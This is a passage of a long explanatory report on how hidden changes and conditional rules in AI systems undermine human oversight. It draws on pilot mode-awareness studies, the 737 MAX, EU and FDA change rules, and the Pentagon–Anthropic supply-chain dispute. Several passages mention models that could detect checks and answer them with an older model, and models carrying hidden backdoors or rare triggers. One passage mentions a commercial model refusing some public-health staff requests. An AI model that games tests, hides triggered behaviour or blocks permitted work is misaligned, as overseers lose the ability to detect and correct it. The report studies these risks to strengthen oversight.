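Anthropic says its own tests missed the faults users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It adds that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and that symptoms differed between platforms, which made the reports seem contradictory. Nobody immediately connected the surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. On 12 September, more than five weeks after the first fault began, Anthropic announced in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, that it had found the causes.

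Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous testing of its live systems, but the next year's problems also reached users. Some staff used a version of Claude Code for testing new features instead of the public build, and two unrelated experiments made the memory bug hard to reproduce. The instruction on length had passed several weeks of internal testing. One evaluation showed a 3% drop only when engineers ran a broader set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt one at a time. Meanwhile, a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks", and some users felt "gaslit" by the company's replies, according to Fortune (2026).

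Because the API was unaffected in 2026, a firm that tested it in response to its programmers' complaints would have found nothing wrong, and might have told them they were imagining the problem. Deployers need to test the same product their staff use, with the same settings.

In both years, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. This was understandable, because people's standards rise and some users will always report a decline. Companies have little reason to publish such accounts unless they find a fault, so these two cases cannot show what proportion of complaints is justified. Specific reports are easier to check than general ones, and Anthropic credits users who posted reproducible examples with helping it find the problems in 2026. Similarly, if a nurse saves three notes that the system misgraded, the hospital can run them through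 the system again.

### Causes and untested conditions

Detecting a change does not show what caused it. The two methods that look for any change cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware. Chauvin and colleagues recorded one case in which the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, probably only because the host had altered how it converts tokens into text. The hospital can narrow the possibilities by restoring its own old prompt or requesting a pinned snapshot. However, it cannot remove lines from the provider's prompt, as Anthropic's engineers did, so it may document a change well and still be unable to explain it.

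A passed test is evidence only about the conditions under which it ran. Checks that examine only one token would miss a change that makes answers end sooner, and a provider could in principle recognise such checks and answer them with the old model. The hospital should also schedule some runs for busy evenings, when the rule about long queues can take effect. Claude Code's memory bug appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour, so a test that opened a new conversation for every case could not have triggered it, even though this is usually good practice.

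## How wrong mental models weaken human oversight

Even if a hospital's tests show that its triage assistant has changed, the nurse on duty has to decide whether to accept each grade it gives. Her decision depends partly on when she thinks the assistant changes. Suppose a rule passes requests to a smaller model whenever more than forty patients are waiting, and the smaller model grades dizzy older patients too low, but the nurse believes that only an update can alter the assistant's behaviour.

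### From expecting an error to correcting it

The nurse's false belief can interfere with every step of correcting a wrong grade. The nurse has to expect the right behaviour, look at the cases where the assistant might go wrong, notice unexpected behaviour, work out what it means and intervene. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* similarly divides a pilot's supervision of an autopilot into fixation (looking directly at something), awareness, understanding, projection and action.

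| Step | What the nurse does if she thinks only updates matter |
|---|---|
| Expect | Assumes the assistant grades as well on a busy evening as on a quiet morning |
| Look | Checks grades closely for a week after each update, then relaxes |
| Notice | Skims past a low grade because the provider has announced nothing |
| Interpret | Blames an update that never happened |
| Intervene | Moves every dizzy patient up the queue, even on quiet days |

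On busy evenings she trusts the assistant too much. After she notices the problem, she overrides correct grades on quiet days, and each of these overrides makes another patient wait longer. The hospital's managers can make a similar mistake. If the rule affects 5% of patients, a random sample of 200 cases will include about 10 of them, but a committee that reviews 200 cases from the mornings after each update may find none.

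Small losses at each step compound. If the nurse has a 90% chance of completing each of the five steps once she has completed the one before, she corrects 59% of wrong grades (0.9⁵). If her false belief lowers her chances of looking, noticing and interpreting to 50% each, she corrects only about 10% (0.9² × 0.5³). These figures are invented, but they show why one false belief can sharply reduce the share of errors she corrects when it affects several steps.

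### Mode awareness in the cockpit

Researchers have studied this problem longest in aviation. A pilot controls an airliner's automation by choosing modes, settings that determine what the automation controls and which targets it follows. The Flight Safety Foundation (2008) quoted Boeing researchers who reported that a typical airliner has about 25 modes. Some modes also change without a command from the pilot, for example when the aircraft reaches a set altitude or when the automation prevents an unsafe manoeuvre. Mode awareness is an operator's knowledge of which mode a system is in and what it will do next.

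Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested the mode awareness of 20 airline pilots. Fourteen had flown aircraft with computerised cockpits for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing training on such an aircraft. Each flew a one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 training simulator. An instructor played the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer introduced failures and recorded what the pilot did.

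Fewer than six pilots had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route. The pilots did much worse when the flight or the instructor's questions involved unusual situations.

| What the pilot had to do or know | Pilots who succeeded, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Disconnect the autothrottle when abandoning a take-off at 40 knots | 4 |
| Predict the two main mode labels during take-off | 5 |
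| Know the altitude at which the go-around mode becomes available | 5 |
| Name all three ways to leave the approach mode | 3 |
| Know what the automation does if the pilot demands too steep a climb | 9 |

In the first task, the autothrottle, which controls engine power, will push the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back if the speed is below 64 knots. Sixteen pilots did not mention disconnecting it, although three realised their omission when the researchers asked. The pilots were describing what they would do, so some might have reacted correctly in a real emergency. Two said they would hold the throttles back by hand just in case.

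The last row of the table describes a behaviour very like a conditional rule. If a pilot demands too steep a climb in one mode, the automation switches to another mode to keep the airspeed safe. All six trainees and five of the experienced pilots did not know this.

Experienced pilots did much better than trainees on only three of the tasks. Sarter and Woods point out that the situations that would expose gaps in pilots' knowledge are rare, and that pilots can avoid modes they understand poorly by sticking to familiar ones. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." A nurse who works mostly quiet mornings could likewise use the triage assistant for years without knowing that the queue rule exists.

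### Looking without noticing

The simulator experiment also suggested that pilots could look at the right display and miss a failure. When the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway failed, the only sign on the main display was that some symbols disappeared. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although the researchers did not time them precisely.

Later researchers used eye-tracking to find out where pilots looked. *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft* (Sarter, 2024), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes a 2006 experiment in which twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a simulator. The pilots never looked at the display to confirm about 40% of the 418 mode changes. They were no more likely to check changes the automation had made than changes they had made themselves.

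A second experiment, published in 2007, found that pilots could look at a wrong mode label without noticing the error. The participants were 20 pilots from two US airlines who flew only the Boeing 747-400, according to *What's it doing now?*, a set of slides about the study (Mumaw, 2000). Three times during a one-hour simulated flight, the researchers displayed a mode label that was wrong for that point in the flight. Each time, between 10 and 12 pilots looked at the label, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once. The false labels did not affect how the aircraft flew, so pilots watching its speed and altitude had no other sign of a problem. The pilots spent only 2.5% of their time looking at the mode labels.

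In another part of the same experiment, the mode did affect the flight. When pilots entered a new cruising altitude, the automation switched to a mode in which the aircraft would not start its descent at the planned point. Four of the 20 pilots corrected the mode in time. Nine of the other 16 had looked at the label and done nothing, perhaps because they did not register which mode it was or did not know what it did. Many of those who missed the descent were surprised. The Boeing researchers quoted in 2008 had found that some pilots wrongly assumed all vertical navigation modes took their target altitudes from the flight plan, a belief that could produce this kind of error.

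A hospital's record that a nurse opened a grade, or even a notice about an update, is weak evidence that she understood it. Mumaw and Billman recommend combining eye-tracking with other measures, and suggest that appropriate action may be the best evidence of awareness.

People can sometimes intervene successfully without understanding what went wrong. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a simulator study of unexpected disturbances, found that pilots generally completed the flight but rarely diagnosed the cause, because they lacked the knowledge or the time. A nurse can move a patient up the queue without knowing why the system's grade was wrong. But if nobody investigates later, the rule that caused the error will affect the next patient too.

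### The function that 737 MAX pilots did not know about

The pilots in these experiments had manuals that described the automation they were supervising, but pilots of the Boeing 737 MAX were not told about the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the aircraft's nose down without their command. Boeing designed MCAS to act when a pilot was flying manually with the flaps up and a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air.

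In 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds. Hours after this redesign was approved, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. AirInsight, an aviation publication, quotes this account from a congressional report and adds that a contract with Southwest Airlines gave Boeing a financial reason to avoid extra pilot training.

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes* explains that in both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor caused MCAS to force the aircraft into repeated dives.

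The secrecy made the first step of oversight almost impossible, because pilots could not expect a function they had never heard of. Other decisions made the later steps harder. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that Boeing had rejected a light to indicate MCAS. Business Jet Traveler reports that an alert meant to tell pilots when the aircraft's sensors disagreed did not work on about 80% of the fleet. Pilots also had little time. Federal guidelines assumed that they would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator.

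The crashes do not show how much telling pilots about MCAS would have helped. Boeing described MCAS to airlines in November 2018, after the first crash, but the second still happened. The test pilot presumably knew the aircraft better than most airline pilots and was still too slow. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, whose Democratic staff wrote the report, blames the crashes on a series of faulty engineering assumptions, Boeing's lack of transparency and weak supervision by the FAA. It also found that the 737 MAX's chief project engineer had approved MCAS without fully understanding it, so Boeing could not have relied on that engineer to explain it to airlines.

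### What carries over to AI

People struggle to learn from experience about rare conditions, such as one that changes an autopilot's mode or one that sends a patient's notes to a smaller model. They may also miss a change when the only sign of it is that something is absent. Some pilots took minutes to notice that symbols had disappeared, and a developer may likewise miss a fallback when a response lacks the usual marker of a handoff.

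Other conditions are very different in the two settings.

| | Airline cockpit | AI triage assistant |
|---|---|---|
| People | Trained crews who practise in simulators | Staff who may have had only a short introduction |
| Modes | Defined in advance and usually shown on a display | Often unnamed, with boundaries that a classifier learned from examples |
| Software | Stays the same during a flight | Can change between two patients |
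| Time to respond | Sometimes seconds | Often minutes, with the patient nearby |

The first three differences suggest that nurses will find oversight harder than pilots do. The last suggests the opposite, since a nurse who doubts a grade can examine the patient or ask a colleague. A hospital therefore cannot use the 40% from the 2006 experiment to estimate how many changes its nurses will miss. The experiments are more useful as a warning that skilled people may miss a change even when it appears on a screen in front of them.

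### Explaining an AI writing assistant

If false beliefs weaken oversight, explaining how a system works might improve oversight. *From Use to Oversight*, a paper presented in April 2026, tested this with its error-prone writing assistant. The researchers chose 48 people who knew little about such tools and randomly assigned each to watch either a four-minute video on using the assistant or a nine-minute version. The longer video also explained that a language model produced likely continuations of the text, that software filtered these before displaying them, and that the user's instructions affected the results. In a seven-question quiz, people who watched the longer video averaged 6.1 correct answers, and the others averaged 5.2.

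Participants then had up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter for a customer service job. They could ask the assistant for suggestions at any point, and it showed up to five at a time. The researchers had put a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

They expected the better-informed group to accept fewer flawed suggestions, but it accepted more.

| | Shorter video | Longer video | p-value |
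|---|---|---|---|
| Share of accepted suggestions that were flawed | 14.6% | 22.6% | 0.08 |
| Flawed suggestions accepted per 300 words | 1.8 | 3.3 | 0.015 |

Both groups exercised some oversight, because they chose flawed suggestions less often than the 40% or so expected if they had accepted suggestions at random. All the participants noticed that the assistant made mistakes, so the better-informed group's difficulty seems to have been in checking or correcting individual suggestions rather than in realising that checks were necessary. The two groups' letters were equally good in relevance, clarity and tone.

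The researchers suggest that learning how the assistant worked may have made people trust it too much. The longer video might also have misled some people, who could have taken "filtered" to mean that the software had removed the mistakes. Or people may have been more tired after a video twice as long.

The effect is uncertain, partly because the pilot study's result was in the opposite direction. The groups also differed in native language, with native English speakers making up 42% of the group that watched the longer video and 67% of the other group. When the researchers took this into account, the difference in flawed suggestions per word was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.07). The experiment is better evidence that an explanation can fail to improve oversight than that it makes oversight worse.

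The assistant also behaved the same way throughout, so the experiment did not test beliefs about when a system changes. None of the experiments described here tested whether clinicians with false beliefs about an AI system's updates or conditional rules make worse decisions about patients. Claims about high-stakes AI therefore rely on analogy and on experiments in other settings.

| Claim | Basis |
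|---|---|
| An update can make people's decisions worse for a while, even if the system becomes more accurate | Experiment, in an online game with small payments |
| Knowing how an AI system works does not guarantee that people will correct its errors | Experiment, with cover letters |
| Trained professionals miss changes in automation, or look at them without understanding | Simulator experiments, with pilots |
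| Clinicians who do not know about a conditional rule will miss its effects | Analogy with pilots |
| A hidden rule in an AI system could contribute to deaths | Analogy with the 737 MAX |

The fourth claim is probably true in at least some cases, because someone who does not know a condition matters has no reason to look for it. How often this would harm patients is unknown.

### Can people provide the oversight that laws require?

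Laws such as the EU's AI Act rely on people to notice and correct AI systems' errors. Evidence from aviation gives critics reason to doubt that people can. If experienced pilots overlook a mode that will stop their aircraft from descending, a busy nurse with much less training may not catch a wrong grade from an AI system. A legal duty to oversee the system would then give patients little protection, and the nurse might be blamed for an error she could not realistically have prevented.

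Better training could help. Mumaw argued in 2000 that pilots were learning how to operate their automation but not why it behaved as it did or when to use each mode, and that airlines expected them to pick up the rest on the job. Mumaw proposed giving them realistic tasks on a desktop simulator and discussing the results. Sarter and Woods also recommended practice in realistic situations, because some pilots could recite facts about the automation but not apply them in flight. *From Use to Oversight* cites some evidence from driving, where people who understood the logic of adaptive cruise control were better at overriding unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to operate it.

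But a hospital can train nurses only on conditions it knows about. If the provider discloses the queue rule, the hospital can have nurses practise grading dizzy patients with and without a long queue. If the provider keeps it secret, the training may reinforce the belief that only updates change the system's behaviour. The next update could also make the training outdated.

A better display could show people a condition when it applies, so they would not have to remember it. *Augmented visualization cues on primary flight display* (2019) tested a cockpit display that put a green border around the relevant readings when the flight mode changed, and reported that this improved pilots' awareness and reduced their perceived workload. However, its evidence for better awareness was how often people looked at the display, and the 747 pilots had looked at false mode labels without noticing anything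 wrong. A plain message such as "Backup model in use: check dizzy patients" might work better for the nurse. The hospital would need to test whether nurses acted on it, and the provider would have to reveal that the backup model was in use.

The remaining possibility is to have someone else check. In the 2006 experiment, the pilot who was flying failed to look at 44% of mode changes, and the other pilot failed to look at 35%. If their lapses were unrelated, both would miss the same change about 15% of the time (0.44 × 0.35). If the other pilot missed only changes that the flying pilot also missed, both would miss the same change 35% of the time, which is no better than the other pilot checking alone.

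Pilots' attention does seem to overlap. Jarvis (2017), in *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit*, tracked the eyes of 17 Boeing 737 crews. When the autopilot was on, both pilots spent less time looking at the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is tilted or climbing, and more time looking at the navigation display. Jarvis concluded that the second pilot could duplicate the first one's weaknesses instead of compensating for them. A second nurse who also thinks only updates matter would be a similarly poor safeguard.

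The hospital could get a more independent check by having a nurse grade some patients from the paper protocol before seeing the assistant's answer. It could select these patients at random from both busy and quiet periods, and investigate if the disagreements were concentrated in one of them. This would work even if neither the nurse nor the hospital knew about the queue rule, although someone would have to think of comparing busy and quiet periods.

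This is a better answer to the critics than training or displays alone, because it depends less on the provider's disclosures and on any one person's mental model. It still does not support the idea that a single nurse can supervise the assistant only by watching its output. It also takes staff time, which the hospital can least spare on busy evenings, when the smaller model is grading the patients.

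## Law, contracts and responsibility when behaviour changes

A hospital cannot count on its nurses to catch every wrong grade a triage assistant gives, and laws in the European Union and the United States only partly require the provider to announce changes to the assistant. These laws require a new assessment of some large or unplanned changes, but a change that moves dizzy patients down the queue can easily fall below the threshold.

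### Duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage. Under the original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, or from 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. A hospital should therefore check which date applies to its system before relying on these duties.

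| Who | Duty | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Supply instructions for use that state the system's accuracy, known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect it, and any changes planned in advance | 13 |
| Provider | Design the system so that people can notice anomalies, override its output and stop it | 14 |
| Provider | Collect and analyse data on how the system performs in use | 72 |
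| Deployer | Follow the instructions, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | 26 |
| Deployer | Monitor the system on the basis of the instructions; if it may present a risk, suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities | 26 |
| Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | 26 |

The duty to describe circumstances that affect accuracy is probably the Act's best protection against conditional rules. If the provider knows that the smaller model grades patients less accurately, a long queue is a known circumstance and the instructions should mention it, even if the rule has been in place since the day of purchase.

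However, the hospital's duty to monitor depends on the same instructions. If they give one accuracy figure for all patients, a hospital can check that figure every month and comply with the Act without ever looking at older patients separately. The Act requires the hospital to choose and train someone who can oversee the assistant, but it gives the nurse no duties of her own. The evidence from aviation leaves doubt about how much one person can notice.

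A provider needs a new assessment only after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Ferrario and Hatherley compare the original assessment to an envelope. A system that changes within the envelope is legally still the same system. They list retraining, recalibration, new software dependencies, redesigned interfaces and shifts in accuracy for particular groups among the changes that can stay within it.

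Suppose the February update raises the assistant's overall accuracy from 88% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on older patients with dizziness from 85% to 75%. If the provider had planned to retrain the assistant and had promised only an overall accuracy figure, the provider could reasonably conclude that no new assessment was due. A regulator might disagree, but would first have to learn about the drop.

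A deployer that makes a substantial modification to a system takes on the provider's duties. The hospital would risk this if it reprogrammed the assistant to decide which patients could go home without seeing a doctor. Replacing a free-text box with a tick-list would probably not count as a substantial modification, although it could change just as many grades.

The company that supplies the underlying language model has separate duties, and the firm that built the assistant must have a written agreement with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The hospital is not a party to that agreement. Abraham and Bucknall add that the Commission's guidelines use a threshold based on computing power to decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as substantially changed. That threshold suits retraining but not a new filter, prompt or routing rule, which may need almost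 no computing power.

### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Manufacturers that expect to retrain their software often would have to apply repeatedly, so the FDA also accepts a predetermined change control plan.

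Ferrario and Hatherley describe an early version of the scheme in which the plan has two parts. One specifies the kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make, and the other sets out how it will test and introduce them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors the device in use. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. The ordinary rule applies to any other change.

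The value of such a plan depends on what it measures. A plan for a triage device might allow retraining every quarter, provided that the new version still recognises at least 90% of urgent cases in each age group. That plan would block an update that fell below 90% for older patients, but the same update might pass if the minimum applied to all patients together.

The EU and the FDA both allow planned changes without a new assessment. The FDA reviews each plan itself, whereas EU law lets providers of many high-risk systems do their own assessment. FDA guidance also recommends that manufacturers use a device's labelling to tell users about the plan and summarise changes as they make them. This would help a hospital's IT department find the date of an update, but a nurse is unlikely to read the labelling during a shift.

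### Two proposals for defining a material change

Laws and codes of practice often use words such as "material" or "substantial" without saying how much behaviour has to change. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

A capability trigger applies when an update moves benchmark scores past a set limit, significantly changes what the model refuses, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The provider would then have to fully re-evaluate the system. A drift trigger applies when answers to a large, fixed collection of prompts shift by more than a set amount, for instance because fewer of them follow the required format. The provider would then update its documentation. A component trigger applies whenever the provider changes a part such as the system prompt, a classifier, the routing or the available tools. The provider would publicly record the change within a fixed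 period, whether or not behaviour had visibly changed.

The component trigger is the easiest to apply because it requires no measurement. It would have put OpenAI's late-night edit to GPT-4o's system prompt on the public record, but it could also produce a very long list of trivial entries. The other two triggers depend on the choice of tests, and Abraham and Bucknall do not specify the limits. They warn that providers might tune their systems to the official tests while behaviour changed in ways the tests don't cover, and suggest rotating the tests or giving some non-public ones to qualified outsiders.

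The other proposal comes from administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions. US agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI in their 2025 inventory, 445 of them "high-impact". An agency must usually give notice and invite comments before amending a binding rule. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that an update can have the same effect as an amendment. If a new model approves far fewer applications for disability benefits, the agency has in practice changed the rule, even though the wording is the same.

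Caputo would judge whether a change is material by four effects:

- on outcomes, such as the approval rate;
- on reasoning, meaning which factors drive the result;
- on particular groups of people;
- on the system's architecture.

The second is unusual because it could require notice even when the results look the same. Caputo imagines a model that used to rely on applicants' work history and now relies on medical evidence. The approval rate might not change, but applicants would need to submit different documents. Caputo suggests detecting such shifts by comparing the model's internal activations on a fixed set of cases. An agency that rents a closed model cannot see those activations. Retraining also usually alters them somewhat, so someone would have to decide which differences matter.

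After a material change, the agency would update a public file on the system, give notice and explain the expected effect. Caputo describes this as lighter than full rulemaking, but also writes that an update that alters the standard being applied should go through the ordinary process for amending a rule. The boundary between these two kinds of change is unclear. Caputo draws a comparison with an existing test for new rules, under which an agency must invite comments again if its final rule differs from the draft in ways the public could not have anticipated.

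Agencies would also benefit from keeping good records, because courts would presume that the technical side of a decision was reasonable if the agency had tested and monitored its system, logged changes and obtained independent verification. People affected by the decision could still win by pointing to a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed.

The table applies the two legal thresholds and the two proposals to the invented triage assistant, assuming for the last column that a public agency runs it.

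| What happens | EU: substantial modification? | FDA: new application? | Abraham and Bucknall: disclosure? | Caputo: notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider retrains the model as planned | No | No, if the authorised plan covers it | If behaviour crosses a threshold | If the effects are material |
| The provider rewords the system prompt, unplanned | Only if compliance or purpose is affected | Only if safety or effectiveness could be significantly affected | Yes | If the effects are material |
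| The hospital replaces a free-text box with a tick-list | Probably not | Probably not | No | Possibly, if outcomes shift |
| The mix of patients changes | No | No | No | No |
| The queue gets long and an old rule takes effect | No | No | No | No |

The last two rows are outside all four schemes because nobody has modified the system. A deployer can learn about the old rule only from a description of how the system works, such as the instructions for use that the EU requires, or by testing on busy evenings.

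The proposals also differ on who should disclose changes. Abraham and Bucknall want the provider to do it, while Caputo wants the agency using the system to do it. An agency cannot give notice of a change it has not heard about, so Caputo's scheme would work much better if providers also kept a log of changed components. The log would show when each change was made, and the agency could then test how it affected its own cases.

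### Contracts and the right to test

A contract can require notice of changes even when the law does not. It can also make changes harder to detect by restricting benchmarking. Among the nine providers that Abraham and Bucknall scored, Cohere bans using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against using their services to compete with them, which could plausibly cover some benchmarking.

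In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to its API under one such clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct rival, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a hospital that reruns its own notes. A hospital that published a comparison of several models, or hired a firm that also builds triage software, might have more reason to worry.

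Meta, DeepSeek and AI21 were the three providers without such restrictions, and none scored above 15 out of 37 for disclosure. The four highest-scoring providers all had restrictive terms. A deployer picking from the nine therefore had to choose between better information from the provider and a clearer right to gather its own.

Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to create a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who benchmark in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider. The protection would help universities and watchdogs most. A private hospital checking its own supplier might not qualify, and would do better to write the right to test into its contract.

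Caputo lists other terms an agency should record when it buys AI, including audit rights, access to data, the ability to move to another supplier, and what the vendor withholds as a trade secret. The hospital could also ask for a dated identifier for every change, a list of conditions under which the assistant switches models, and a few weeks' access to the old version after each update so it could run January's notes through both versions. However, the firm that built the assistant can promise only what its own suppliers have promised it, and a single hospital has little power over a large AI company.

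### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has much more bargaining power. Its 2026 dispute with Anthropic began over contract terms and became an argument about whether a provider could change a model the armed forces were already using.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the Pentagon and Anthropic came to disagree over Claude's terms of use. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. The terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that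 Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree, and it refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that the company would be designated a supply chain risk and barred military contractors from doing any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March.

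Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had been negotiating the contract, gave the reasons in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or "alter the behavior of the model" during military operations, that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or backdoors. These warnings concern three separate powers: accessing a running model, supplying the next one, and shaping behaviour during training.

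Anthropic's executives stated that the company has no access to the model after handing it to the Pentagon or its main contractor. Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not intervene. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see whether the Pentagon followed them.

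The government offered no evidence against this, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. At the summary judgment stage, the government's lawyers wrote that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern". The court treated the government as having conceded that the risk of interference during an operation was unfounded.

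Control over future versions was divided. Anthropic trains a new Claude model to replace the deployed one, rather than patching it as a software firm patches a program. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies then test the new model with prompts that imitate real use, and the Pentagon decides whether and when to deploy it. The government argued that a new version might be "poisoned" with hard-to-detect flaws. But it produced no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and did not claim that its audit of existing Anthropic technology had found anything malicious.

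The concern about trained-in behaviour has the most technical substance. A model that cannot change can still surprise its user, because it may respond to a condition nobody has tested. The government feared that Anthropic might "surreptitiously alter" a model in advance to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements. CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 suggest that training can leave a model with odd responses to particular words, such as "Tibet", even if nobody intended them. Someone who wanted to hide such a response could choose a much rarer trigger. The Pentagon's tests are therefore good evidence about the situations they imitate, but weaker evidence about others.

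This applies to every supplier, though, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government argued that the difference was its lack of trust in Anthropic, which it based on the company's public criticism and its conduct in the negotiations.

A hospital that reaches its model through an API is in a much weaker position than the Pentagon was.

| Power | Claude Gov at the Pentagon | The hospital's triage assistant |
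|---|---|---|
| Changing the system while it is in use | Anthropic had no access | Providers can change filters, routing or prompts at any time |
| Introducing a new model | The Pentagon tests it and decides | Providers decide; pinning a snapshot only delays the change |
| Shaping behaviour through training | Anthropic | The model's developer |

One incident in the case shows how easily people can confuse versions. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The government's lawyers repeatedly cited these refusals in court, but the agency had not been using Claude Gov. The commercial version has safeguards that can intervene in real time, which Claude Gov's monitor could not do. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem, and nothing in the record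 suggests that the agency suspected malice.

The court wrote that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which the company could easily have corrected if asked. That would make the memorandum an example of a deployer misunderstanding when its system can change. But the court also found that the stated reasons were a pretext, so the memorandum may not show what officials believed. The Pentagon staff who tested and approved each model presumably knew how a new version reached them. If so, the department had the right information, but the memorandum did not reflect it.

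### Two laws and two outcomes

The government relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems because of the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert them. It also covered the wider bans announced on 27 February. The court suspended all these measures in March and ruled on 27 August.

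The court held that the 2010 law deals with covert acts, not with a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. It found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public statements, given it no chance to respond beforehand, and acted arbitrarily. It also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps, since Hegseth had not explained why milder measures would not work and the risk assessment came from the wrong official. The court noted that Michael had emailed Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the designation, saying they were "very close" to agreeing a contract.

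Anthropic won only part of its case. The court rejected its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers and dismissed some claims against individual agencies. It also stressed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) explains that the second designation relied on a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic challenged the designation at the federal appeals court in Washington, which refused in April to suspend it. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Judge Gregory Katsas said at the hearing in May that the model might still be "unpredictable", and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no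 evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion two to one, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for seeing a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

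The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief for the government in Washington. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a vendor's ability to withhold, alter or set conditions on important technology can be an operational risk even if the vendor means no harm. This is persuasive about future models, which Anthropic could decline to supply, but much less so about the deployed model, which Anthropic could not access. The argument would also apply to most companies that sell AI to the armed forces.

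On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the exclusion under the 2018 law stands. The California ruling does not remove it, because that case concerned the other designation and the wider bans.

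### Who answers for harm?

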